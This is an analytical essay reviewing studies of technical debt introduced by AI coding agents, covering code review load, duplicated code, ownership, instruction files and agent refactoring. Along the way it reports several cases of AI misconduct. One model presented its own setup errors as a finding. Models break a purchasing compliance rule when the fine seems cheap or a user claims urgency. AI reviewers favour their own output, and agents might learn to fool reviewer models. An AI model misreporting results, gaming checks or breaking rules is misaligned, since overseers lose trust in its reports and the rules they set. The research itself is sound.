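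Agents' pull requests also merge several times faster than people's and attract less discussion per changed line. This could mean reviewers look less carefully, or that the developer had already corrected the work before submitting it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues contrast their trend, in which more changes get a reviewer, with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if each reviewer is looking less carefully.

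Acceptance rates are a poor measure of debt. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the acceptance rate for agents' pull requests was highest, at 68.2%, in the third of four quarters of its repositories' development. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites evidence that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, and that this was true of Claude Code even when compared with human pull requests from the same authors and projects. But a rejection may have nothing to do with the code. According to *Who Finishes the Job?*, Peralta and colleagues found clear agent failures in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests. Acceptance is no better a guide. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which being merged was a poor indicator of the code's later quality.

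Reviewers often don't explain why they reject a change. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites an inspection of 717 closed agent pull requests that found no visible reason for 33% of rejections. Nobody can use an unexplained rejection to correct an agent's instructions.

### Redundant code in agents' pull requests

Because tests don't detect duplicated code, teams rely on reviewers to object to it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured how often agents and people add such code and how reviewers react. They used 3,858 pull requests to Python projects with more than 500 GitHub stars. Measuring redundancy takes a lot of computation, so they measured it only for the 617 pull requests to crewAI, the project with the most pull requests in their data.

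The researchers expected AI models to rewrite existing logic in different words instead of copying it, so tools that search for copied text would miss much of this redundancy. Instead, the researchers used a model that turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. For each new function *f* in a pull request, they calculated the similarity, cos(**v**(*f*), **v**(*g*)), with every function *g* already in the project. Functions that do similar things should score close to 1. Each pull request's score was the highest similarity between any of its new functions and any existing one. A second tool excluded functions that the author had only moved or renamed.

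| Average | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per changed file | 23.78 | 23.01 |
| Lines removed per changed file | 16.60 | 25.51 |
| Redundancy score per pull request (crewAI only) | 0.2867 | 0.1532 |

The agents' redundancy score was 1.87 times the human score (p < 0.001). Standard complexity measures showed little difference between the two, with 85% of the file changes scoring zero, so a team relying on those measures would not have noticed the redundancy.

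The researchers then used a language model to classify the emotions in human reviewers' comments on all 3,858 pull requests. Most comments were neutral for both groups. Neutral comments, joy and sadness were more common in reviews of agents' work, while anger, disgust, fear and surprise were more common in reviews of people's work. Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers relax because agents' code looks plausible and passes its tests, so they don't check whether the project already contains the same logic. They suggest that training models to please people may contribute to code that only looks right on the surface.

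The redundancy result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how it scores a pull request that adds no functions. If such pull requests score 0, the averages depend partly on how often each group adds functions. Suppose every pull request with a new function scores 0.6, whoever wrote it. If 48% of agents' pull requests and 26% of people's added a function, the averages would match the published ones even though both groups reused existing code equally well. An average of 0.29 is also far below the score of a near-copy, and the agents' excess was mainly in the middle range, from 0.3 to 0.8. The result is reasonable evidence that agents' changes to this one project overlapped more with existing code, but weak evidence that agents were twice as likely to duplicate a function.

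The claim that reviewers have a blind spot for duplication has even less support. A reviewer who writes "please use the existing helper function" has noticed the duplication, but the comment would probably count as neutral. People may also see little point in getting angry with an agent. To test the claim, someone would have to count how many reviewers objected in pull requests that contain real duplicates. A much larger study of reviewers' experience found that reviewers in other projects do notice the problem.

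### More changes than reviewers can read

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590, mostly in August 2026. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Of those who were already working before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with the number of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. The table shows how often respondents encountered several problems and whether this was more or less often than before.

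| Problem | At least half the time | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The code repeated existing functionality | 27% | 39% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
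| The same kinds of mistakes appeared across pull requests | 23% | 24% | 32% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the increase in repeated functionality (p = 0.09). The response rate was only 9%, and people who were unhappy with review may have been more likely to respond. Still, the first three rows describe reviewers under the same kind of pressure as developers near a release. One interviewee said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

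When a team receives more changes but has no more time to review them, the number of undetected shortcuts can grow faster than the number of changes. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for review and receives 40 changes, eight of which contain a shortcut. It spends an hour on each change and catches half of the shortcuts, so four get through. With agents, the same team submits 80 changes, 16 of which contain a shortcut. It now has half an hour for each change, and if it catches only 30% of the shortcuts, about 11 get through. The number of changes has doubled, but the number of undetected shortcuts has nearly tripled, even though the agents take shortcuts no more often than the team does.

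Reviewers used to save time by relying on what they knew about the author. In a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, cited in *Merged, Not Measured*, an author's history with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. This shortcut works less well when reviewers don't know how much of a change the author has read. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said every pull request now needed the scrutiny he would give an intern's code.

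Some faults get through review because they are hard to see in the change alone. Another interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but changed how nearly all users viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging the code. To catch this, a reviewer would have needed to know how the rest of the product worked, which takes longer than reading the change.

### What people and agents learn from a review

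Review has become less useful for teaching. In the same survey, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. An interviewee who used to train engineers through review called himself "a pass through back to these LLMs". Reviewers may still learn about the code, since respondents were almost evenly split on whether review had become less valuable for understanding it. One interviewee refused to let his review agent run by itself because reading changes was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

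An agent usually starts its next task without any memory of the last review. A reviewer who tells a colleague about an existing function may never have to repeat the advice, but for an agent someone has to write it down. One interviewee blocked a pull request and received a very similar one a month later. In the survey, though, more people said they saw repeated mistakes less often than said they saw them more often. Newman and colleagues chose their interviewees mostly for heavy review loads, and suggest that these people may see such problems more than most developers do.

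Written instructions may explain part of the improvement. More than half of respondents (55%) had used or seen reusable instructions that give an AI reviewer a team's expectations, and 25% had seen teams add the results of human reviews to these instructions. Some teams give the same instructions to the agents that write code. This can spread a correction faster than teaching people one by one, because every later agent session can read it, but it also spreads mistakes. One interviewee found that agents treated documented decisions as strict rules, which nobody had intended.

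### AI models as reviewers

Of Newman and colleagues' respondents, 82% had used AI for code review. Most thought it had improved the quality of their reviews (78%, against 4% who thought it had made them worse) and their speed (68% against 11%). Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. AI probably wasn't slowing them down, since several interviewees had adopted it because they were overwhelmed. But if AI review solved the problem of volume, its users should have had less difficulty keeping up, and the researchers found no sign of this.

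AI reviewers can catch shortcuts that pass tests. The swallowed error in ArchiveBox lasted only hours because developers acted on an automated reviewer's comments. But in the survey, 54% of respondents said AI comments missed at least one important issue at least half the time, and 35% said the comments were inaccurate that often. Respondents blamed some of the incorrect comments on the AI's lack of knowledge about the project, which is also a likely reason for an agent to duplicate a function.

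Evidence on whether people review code better than AI is limited. Newman and colleagues cite repository studies in which human and AI comments were useful in different ways, and they describe the evidence on AI's effect on the quality and speed of review as mixed. Human and AI reviewers are hard to compare in a live project because people choose which changes to give to the AI and often read its comments before writing their own. A controlled comparison would give both kinds of reviewer the same changes with known faults, including duplicated and tangled code, and count the faults each missed.

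If the same AI model writes and reviews code, it may miss the same faults both times. Suppose a change contains 100 faults and each of two reviews catches 60. If the reviews miss faults independently, the second catches 24 of the remaining 40, leaving 16. If both reviews miss exactly the same faults, all 40 remain. Similarly, an agent that didn't recognise a problem when writing the code may not recognise it when reading the code back.

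In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had AI models do tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI normally do. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Analysing the results didn't lead it to look for the mistake in its own setup.

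Models may also judge their own work too kindly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng) defines self-preference as a model scoring its own output higher than others' when people consider them equally good. Such a preference could lead an AI reviewer to accept an agent's clumsy function or recommend replacing a person's neat one. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks at Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so a lenient reviewer could overlook many faults. However, scoring finished work is a different task from searching one pull request for faults.

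Studies differ on how general this bias is. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability didn't reduce the bias and could make it worse. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) reports a contrasting result from tests of four models that revised text to follow instructions.

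The kind of task may explain the disagreement. Guey and Bougault used instructions that someone can verify were followed, which leaves less room for taste. It is much harder to verify whether a function belongs in a different module, so self-preference is more likely to affect judgements about technical debt than about whether a program works.

Using a different model as the reviewer should reduce self-preference, but two models can still share blind spots if they learned from similar code. They can also make the same mistakes if they work from the same written instructions, because both lack whatever the instructions leave out. Newman and colleagues' respondents found it very useful to run several AI reviews of one change, though interviewees noted that the reviews sometimes caught the same issues. A person who knows the project is still the most likely to find what the models miss, and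 has more time to look if an AI review has already removed the simple faults. This seems to be happening, as 71% of respondents said their own reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent.

### Whether an agent works differently for a reviewer

A developer who expects a critical reviewer may tidy the code before submitting it, to avoid embarrassment or a second round of changes. An agent has no career and usually no memory of earlier reviewers, so the prospect of review can affect its work only through its instructions or training.

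The closest evidence on instructions comes from Deaconu and colleagues' experiment, in which one prompt combined a threat with the promise of a later review. The prompt didn't lead to better code, but the effect of the promised review can't be separated from that of the threat. A better test would tell one group of agents that a maintainer will read the code, tell a second to avoid duplication, and tell a third neither. If only the instruction to avoid duplication helped, teams would do better to write down their standards than to warn agents about a reviewer.

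Review could have a stronger effect during training, because the reviewer's verdict could count towards the agent's score. An agent that scores badly for duplicated code should produce less of it, even when nobody will review the result. But it might also learn to write flawed code that the reviewer approves, especially if the reviewer is a model that predictably misses certain problems. The training methods described earlier mostly reward passing tests, so for many agents, review doesn't yet affect the score.

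Teams get some of the benefit without changing what the agent expects by requiring a review of the pull request, by its author or an AI model, before it reaches a human reviewer. The agent then revises its code in response. This was the most popular remedy in Newman and colleagues' survey. Among remedies that didn't depend on AI, 27% of respondents put a self-review step among the two most helpful. One engineering manager asks his team to run a review agent before submitting and later repeats the review to check whether they did. The survey measured only what people found helpful, so it doesn't show that the merged code was better.

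Developers who submit an agent's code can still feel embarrassed by a bad review, but the feeling seems to be getting weaker. In a survey, 31% of respondents agreed that authors now take comments on their code less personally, and 12% disagreed. That makes reviews more pleasant, but it may also mean that authors feel less responsible for the code. One interviewee asked authors why they hadn't done something differently and was told, "AI just did this and I left it like that". Some authors submit unfinished work because they expect the reviewer to find the problems. Reviewers can give authors a reason to read the agent's code before submitting it by sending back any change the author can't explain.

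## Ownership and time reserved for repair

Code review can keep a shortcut out of the main codebase, but someone still has to deal with the shortcuts that get through. Ownership makes a particular person responsible for them, which gives that person a reason to take fewer shortcuts. Reserved time lets a team make repairs without missing a deadline.

The copied payment code shows why ownership might work. A developer who makes all the later changes starts losing time at the fifth, but one who makes only a tenth of them loses none until the team has made more than 40.

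### Ownership and defects

In the best-known study, *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues compared ownership with software failures in Microsoft's Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each component, they measured the main contributor's share of the work and the number of minor contributors, people who had changed the component but had little experience of it. Components with more minor contributors had more defects. According to *U Owns the Code That Changes* (2023), the link remained after Bird and colleagues controlled for the components' size, complexity and amount of change.

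Bird and colleagues suspected that when a component has no clear point of contact, developers communicate badly, pursue conflicting goals and write inconsistent interfaces. They recommended reviewing minor contributors' changes more carefully and discussing those changes with the main owners first.

Other researchers have had mixed results. Greiler and colleagues found a similar correlation in files and directories from four Microsoft products. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (2010), by Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, found one of varying strength in Windows Vista, Eclipse and Firefox. *Governing the Commons* (2024) describes a study of seven open-source projects in which ownership mattered much less than the size of a module or the number of recent changes. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) found only a weak correlation between minor contributors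 and bugs at the company Brightsquid, although high ownership was still associated with better code.

*Code Ownership* (2024) suggests that studies disagree partly because some measure ownership by commits and others by lines. Someone who adds 1,000 lines in one commit owns a lot of the code when ownership is measured by lines, but very little when it is measured by commits.

None of these studies shows that appointing an owner prevents defects. People from other teams may step in to fix a faulty component, so the defects could explain the minor contributors. The studies also measure ownership by who wrote the code, so a main contributor who has moved to another team still counts as an owner but may no longer be responsible for it.

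Teams can also share responsibility through collective ownership, in which anyone on the team may change any part of the code. In one survey of 109 experienced agile developers, about half used it. *Governing the Commons* cites a survey of 56 teams at a large US company, which found that collective ownership and coding standards both played a role in technical quality. So a team may not need a single owner for each file if everyone follows the same standards.

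### Repairing one's own debt

Developers might repair debt in their own code sooner than a colleague would because they remember why they wrote it that way. Reputation could matter too, since an owner is easier to trace when something fails. The developers in Austin's plant case expected the crash to come when their part in it was less obvious, but developers who kept ownership of their code could not count on that. Developers who repair their own faults also learn what problems their shortcuts caused.

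The evidence is strongest for memory. In *The lifecycle of Technical Debt*, Tan and colleagues followed 312 debt items in five projects. Developers took less time when the same person handled consecutive steps, such as identifying a debt and then repairing it. Identification was often the slow part, taking around a year, while developers might then resolve the debt within days.

Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026), in *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt*, studied 896 architectural debts in ten Apache projects, such as dependencies that crossed the intended boundaries between modules. Developers had repaid all of them, but only 18.5% were repaid by the person who introduced them. Developers who repaid their own debts had fixed about 90% of these within 1,000 days, while other developers took more than 3,000 days to reach the same share.

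This gap could arise even if authors have no advantage. Suppose half of all debts take one year to repair and half take five, whoever does the work, and every developer leaves after two years. Authors can then repair only the one-year debts, so their repairs look much faster. But after just 30 days, authors had already repaired 18% of their debts and other developers 6% of theirs. Departures are unlikely to explain much of that early gap, although authors may have chosen the easiest repairs.

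An earlier study, *Does it matter who pays back Technical Debt?* (Tan, Feitosa and Avgeriou, 2021), used static analysis to track debt in Python projects and found no such advantage. Developers who had introduced an issue made about half of the fixes, but they did not fix their own issues significantly faster than others did. The type of debt may explain the conflicting results. Anyone can remove an unused variable, but a developer may need to know why two modules were connected in order to separate them.

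For *Do practitioners intentionally self-fix Technical Debt and why?*, Tan, Feitosa and Avgeriou (2021) surveyed 181 people from 17 open-source communities. Most said they often repaired their own technical debt deliberately, and a sense of responsibility was a common reason. People who feel responsible may have been more willing to answer the survey.

### What changes when the author is an agent

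A coding agent often starts a session with no memory of earlier ones. The essay *Agents and Acquiring Debt* (willowbl00, 2026) describes every agent as "the new hire on day one, forever." An agent can read the current code and the commit history, but these often don't include the alternatives that someone rejected.

The agent also faces no consequences for taking a shortcut. If it copies the payment code today, a later session may use more tokens because of the copy, but the agent doesn't pay for those tokens, and the extra work can't influence the earlier choice. An agent's code therefore doesn't benefit from anything like reputation or experience unless someone builds a substitute for them.

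The simplest substitute is a named person who answers for the agent's code. A human owner can remember past decisions and has a reason to avoid future trouble. People do sometimes fix agents' code. Liu and colleagues, for example, describe an unsafe command that Copilot added and a developer later removed. But nobody seems to have compared similar agent-written code with and without a named owner, so the case for a human owner rests on the older studies of people.

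Those studies concern people who wrote much of the code they owned. Someone who accepts an agent's change without reading it is responsible for code they don't know. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) calls the result comprehension debt, which builds up when working code enters a system before anyone understands it well enough. Some participants accepted this debt under sustained delivery pressure despite recognising the risk. One said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code."

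A named owner helps only if that person has time to understand the code. The developer who generated 65,000 lines in five days could have been listed as the owner of every file without being able to explain most of them.

### Notes that outlast a session

Teams can give agents a form of memory by keeping instructions in the repository, usually in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. The file might cover how to run the tests, where to find each part of the program, and which existing function to use for payments.

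*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarises several tests of instruction files. In one, the files didn't consistently help agents complete more tasks, and they raised costs. In another, which used 124 pull requests, agents typically finished sooner and produced fewer tokens with a file than without one. In a third, agents resolved more tasks after researchers refined the files by testing them on artificial bugs. The content of a file probably matters more than whether one exists.

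Agents follow these notes closely, which is a problem when the notes are wrong. In one experiment, instruction files required coding conventions that conflicted with the existing code, and agents followed the files in 90.1% of the choices researchers scored. In another, agents chose the better solution in 100% of cases when the notes recommended good practice, 33% when there were no notes, and 0% when the notes recommended worse practice.

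Mehtiyev and colleagues took three outdated instructions from real projects and gave two models 22 bug-fixing tasks. Each run included an outdated instruction, a corrected version, or neither. One instruction gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs.

The agents still fixed nearly all the bugs, so a check of the final code would have missed the problem. But with the outdated command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run than with the correct one, an increase of about a third. In 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The way agents shortened the command's output also made the system report success.

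No agent corrected the outdated note in the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Such a note is therefore a small technical debt. Correcting it takes a one-line edit, but leaving it in place for 500 similar sessions would add about 1,000 tool calls. A human colleague who ran into the same error might also work around it without reporting it, but would probably remember it the next time.

Deleting the outdated test command didn't solve the problem either, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests, which took as many tool calls as working with the outdated command. Notes can replace some of an owner's memory, but someone has to be responsible for keeping them current. The agents in this experiment were only told to fix bugs, so a team might get better results by asking agents to correct any outdated instructions they find.

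### Giving an agent its own faults

If a manager asks a developer to repair the faults she introduced, she may write more careful code next time. A team can also send a bug back to the agent that wrote the code, but unless the agent has a record of its earlier work, it will approach the bug much as any other agent would.

In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents did worse when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on the developers' changes, so the evidence doesn't suggest that agents have an advantage on their own code. The experiment tested new maintenance tasks, though, and an agent might still be good at repairing a specific fault that someone points out.

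Some developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* return faulty code to an agent and ask it to analyse and fix the bug, then run the existing tests. The paper lists this practice as 53.9% effective and warns that it bypasses comprehension debt without reducing it. The team can keep working, but it depends more on the agent because nobody has learned how the code works.

An agent's developer could make the effort of later changes count by training the model on sequences of tasks in the same code and scoring each sequence as a whole. If the score included the effort used, copying the payment code would raise the score on the first task but lower it each time a later task changed that code. With the figures used earlier, copying would still score better in a sequence with fewer than four such changes, so short sequences could teach the wrong habit. If the score measured only whether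 the tests passed, the extra effort would not affect it.

### When a penalty becomes a price

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that telling an agent a shortcut will have a penalty can backfire. They tested twelve AI models as purchasing assistants, not as coding agents. A regulation required the company to use suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest certified one charged $5,200.

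When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it again obeyed every time. The $2,400 fine equalled the money saved by breaking the rule, so the violation paid off on average unless an audit was certain.

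Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as the price of extra care. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100% to 48%, but five of the twelve models obeyed the rule every time with or without the small fine.

Treating technical debt as a trade-off isn't always bad. If an agent has to choose between two acceptable designs, a realistic estimate of the later work each would require could help it choose. But a rule against deleting failing tests probably shouldn't be enforced with a small penalty, because the agent might decide that deleting them is worth the penalty.

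Deadline pressure also reduced compliance with the rule. With a neutrally worded regulation and an unlikely fine, no model obeyed more than 9% of the time once an employee claimed the purchase was urgent. Some models rarely obeyed even without that claim. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast did so only 8% of the time. Models that had broken the rule often corrected themselves when the employee asked them to double-check, so asking for a second check may be safer than relying on a small fine.

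### Time set aside for repair

An owner who never has time for repairs can't stop the debt from growing. Kuutila and colleagues describe a study by Staudenmayer and colleagues of a big software company that introduced buffer periods. After several weeks of regular development, coding paused and people chose how to use the time. They could reflect on the work so far and adjust to new requirements. Teams with buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates.

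This is encouraging, but it isn't direct evidence about technical debt. A schedule with spare time is easier to keep even if nobody repairs anything. Since coding stopped during the buffers, people presumably did little refactoring then, though they may have planned some. To find out whether buffers reduce debt, researchers would have to compare how long similar changes took before and after the company introduced the buffers.

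A refactoring budget is more specific, because the team may spend the time only on improving code. The closest evidence is a study of Windows 7, cited in *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which a dedicated refactoring effort reduced dependencies between modules and defects after release. But the study covered a dedicated effort on one product, not a fixed share of every sprint, and it doesn't show how large that share should be.

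Setting aside a little time for repair every week could even be a poor way to use that time. Horikawa and colleagues also cite a study in which fewer than 10% of refactorings removed code smells and more than 30% introduced new ones. Another study found measurable improvement only from large, systematic refactoring. If these findings are typical, a team might gain more from one full week of repair every ten weeks than from half a day every week.

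Reserving days for refactoring may help mainly by making the work harder to cancel. In the earlier sprint example, the team dropped refactoring first when someone fell ill. If managers treat the reserved days as spare capacity, they will cut those days first too.

### Whether slack protects quality

Extra time may not always help. In Austin's model, easing deadlines can push a team below the level of deadline pressure at which developers benefit from being honest.

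Time reserved for repair creates a similar problem, even if deadlines stay the same. This argument extends Austin's game and is not his own. Suppose the reserved time lets developers quietly repair half their shortcuts before those shortcuts cause harm. In the worked example, the expected quality penalty for a lone shortcut falls from 2 to 1, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75.

If 60% of deadlines are unrealistic, reserving time for repair gives developers who would have been honest a reason to take shortcuts on all the tasks with those deadlines. They repair half, so 30% of all tasks still contain a shortcut, where Austin would have expected none. If 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, developers were already taking shortcuts on all of those tasks, and the reserved time cuts the share of tasks that still contain one from 40% to 20%.

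The harmful case is probably less common than the model suggests. The students who played Austin's game kept taking shortcuts well above the threshold, so a real team is unlikely to start with zero shortcuts. A team can also avoid much of the problem by requiring developers to list the shortcuts they want to repair, which makes them visible.

Cost and simulation models differ in their assumptions about easing the schedule. Among those that Kuutila and colleagues list, four assume that total effort rises, three that it falls and two that it stays the same. None has a listed assumption about how an eased schedule affects quality.

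### What agents improve when they refactor

A team can have an agent refactor code at any time, without waiting for a quiet week, as long as the team pays for the computation and someone checks the result. The main uncertainty is whether the agent will make repairs that matter.

Horikawa and colleagues examined 14,998 agent commits in open-source Java projects. In 26.1% of them, the agent explicitly set out to refactor. Medium-level changes, such as moving part of a long method into a new one, typically removed about 15 lines from a class and made it slightly simpler. But the median change in the number of code smells was zero, though a few commits removed many.

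Agents also rarely refactored code to reduce duplication, the problem in the payment example. This was the main purpose of 1.1% of their refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% for people. The comparison is rough, because the human figure comes from an earlier survey of Microsoft developers, while an AI model classified the purposes of the agents' commits. But it fits the evidence that agents often overlook existing functions.

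*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) found that agents' commits improved a given quality attribute in 22.5% of the changes on average. Both studies observed agents in ordinary use, so the results may reflect modest requests as much as limited ability.

*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) tested whether agents refactor better when a tool identifies problems in the code. An agent refactored 24,620 short programs twice, once on its own and once when it could request reports from CodeScene, a static analysis tool that lists code smells and scores each file from 1 to 10. A refactoring counted as successful if the score rose and the program still passed its tests.

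| Language | Successful, own judgement | Successful, with reports | Passed tests, own judgement | Passed tests, with reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 17.6% | 42.8% | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| Java | 33.6% | 54.8% | 77.2% | 68.6% |
| Python | 34.4% | 60.3% | 82.4% | 78.7% |

Without the reports, the agent mostly renamed things. With them, it more often split long methods into smaller ones, which is closer to what developers mean by repaying debt. This suggests the agent could do more useful work than it did unprompted. It also used three to five times as many tokens with the reports.

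The improvement is less certain than the success rates suggest, because the score used to guide the agent was also used to evaluate its work. Some repairs also created new problems. When the agent split up Java methods, it often had to pass long lists of values between the pieces, and the number of methods with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825.

Many refactorings broke the program. Even without the reports, 38% of the C++ versions failed. The agent was a small open-weight model and couldn't see the tests, so a stronger agent in a well-tested project should do better. But the experiment is a reason for caution with old code that has few tests, which often has the worst debt.

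The reports were least helpful on the worst code. Below a starting score of about 4.9 in C++ and 7.1 in Python, the reports made a successful refactoring less likely, mainly because the agent attempted bigger changes and broke more programs. When those bigger changes worked, they raised the score more. Few of the programs had very low scores, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

It isn't known whether such gains last. Horikawa and colleagues compared code immediately before and after each commit. They call for studies that track defects and how much effort later changes take. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), Coppola, Esposito and colleagues plan to compare how debt grows across releases when agents and people make the same fixes, but they have not yet published results.

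Researchers will have to choose their measures carefully. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) re-examines the claim that agents write "disposable code", which developers merge quickly but soon change or delete. It argues that whether the claim holds depends on how researchers measure survival. Early deletion could mean that the code was poor, or that replacing it had become easy.

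### When repair gets cheaper

Agents may make it practical to clear old technical debt. A team that could never spare a month to reorganise its payment code might hand the job to an agent. willowbl00 welcomes this but warns that easy refactoring can disrupt code that other people are building on and leave them with more code they don't understand.

Faster repair also changes whether a shortcut makes sense. In the payment example, the shortcut saves two days and merging the copies later takes three, so a team that takes the shortcut and repairs it immediately loses a day. If an agent speeds up only the repair, to 0.3 days, the same plan saves 1.7 days. But if agents make all coding ten times faster, the shortcut saves just 0.2 days and the repair takes 0.3, so the plan loses time again.

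A backlog of debt grows when the shortcuts a team creates each week take more time to repair than the team has reserved. Suppose a team creates ten shortcuts a week, each takes four hours to repair, and the team reserves 40 hours a week for repairs. The backlog stays the same. If the team creates 100 shortcuts a week with agents, but each takes only 24 minutes to repair, the same 40 hours are still just enough.

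In general, if a team creates *c* shortcuts a week, reserves *H* hours for repairs and needs *t* hours for each one, the backlog grows by *c* − *H*/*t* a week. Multiplying *c* by ten and dividing *t* by ten leaves a balanced backlog balanced. Small changes to the assumptions upset this balance:

| Situation with agents | Weekly change in the backlog |
|---|---|
| The team still reserves 40 hours, and every repair takes 24 minutes | 0 |
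| The team reserves only 20 hours because repair has become cheap | +50 |
| A person also spends half an hour checking each repair | +56 |
| One repair in five creates a new shortcut | +20 |
| Five of the 100 shortcuts still take a person four hours each | +4.5 |

The largest increase comes from human checking. An agent's part of a repair takes 24 minutes, but the whole repair takes 54, so the team finishes only about 44 a week. Even if the agent's part took no time, 40 hours of checking would cover only 80 repairs, and the backlog would still grow by 20 a week.

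Even the smallest increase creates a serious backlog. The team spends 38 hours a week on the 95 easy repairs, which leaves two hours, enough for half of one difficult repair. After 50 weeks, 225 difficult repairs are waiting, which would take 900 hours of human work.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) builds this distinction into a simulation of teams that combine people and agents. A refactoring agent can reduce ordinary technical debt without help, but changes to the system's architecture have to wait for human review. Faster work on features and bugs adds to both. These are assumptions rather than measurements, but they match the difference between removing an unused variable and separating two interdependent modules.

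Even a stable backlog can cause more extra work when a team uses agents. If each shortcut waits a week for repair, the team with agents has 100 shortcuts in its code at any time instead of ten, and it makes more changes that could run into them. Debt in code that nobody touches causes no extra work, so the team should use its reserved hours first on the code it is about to change.
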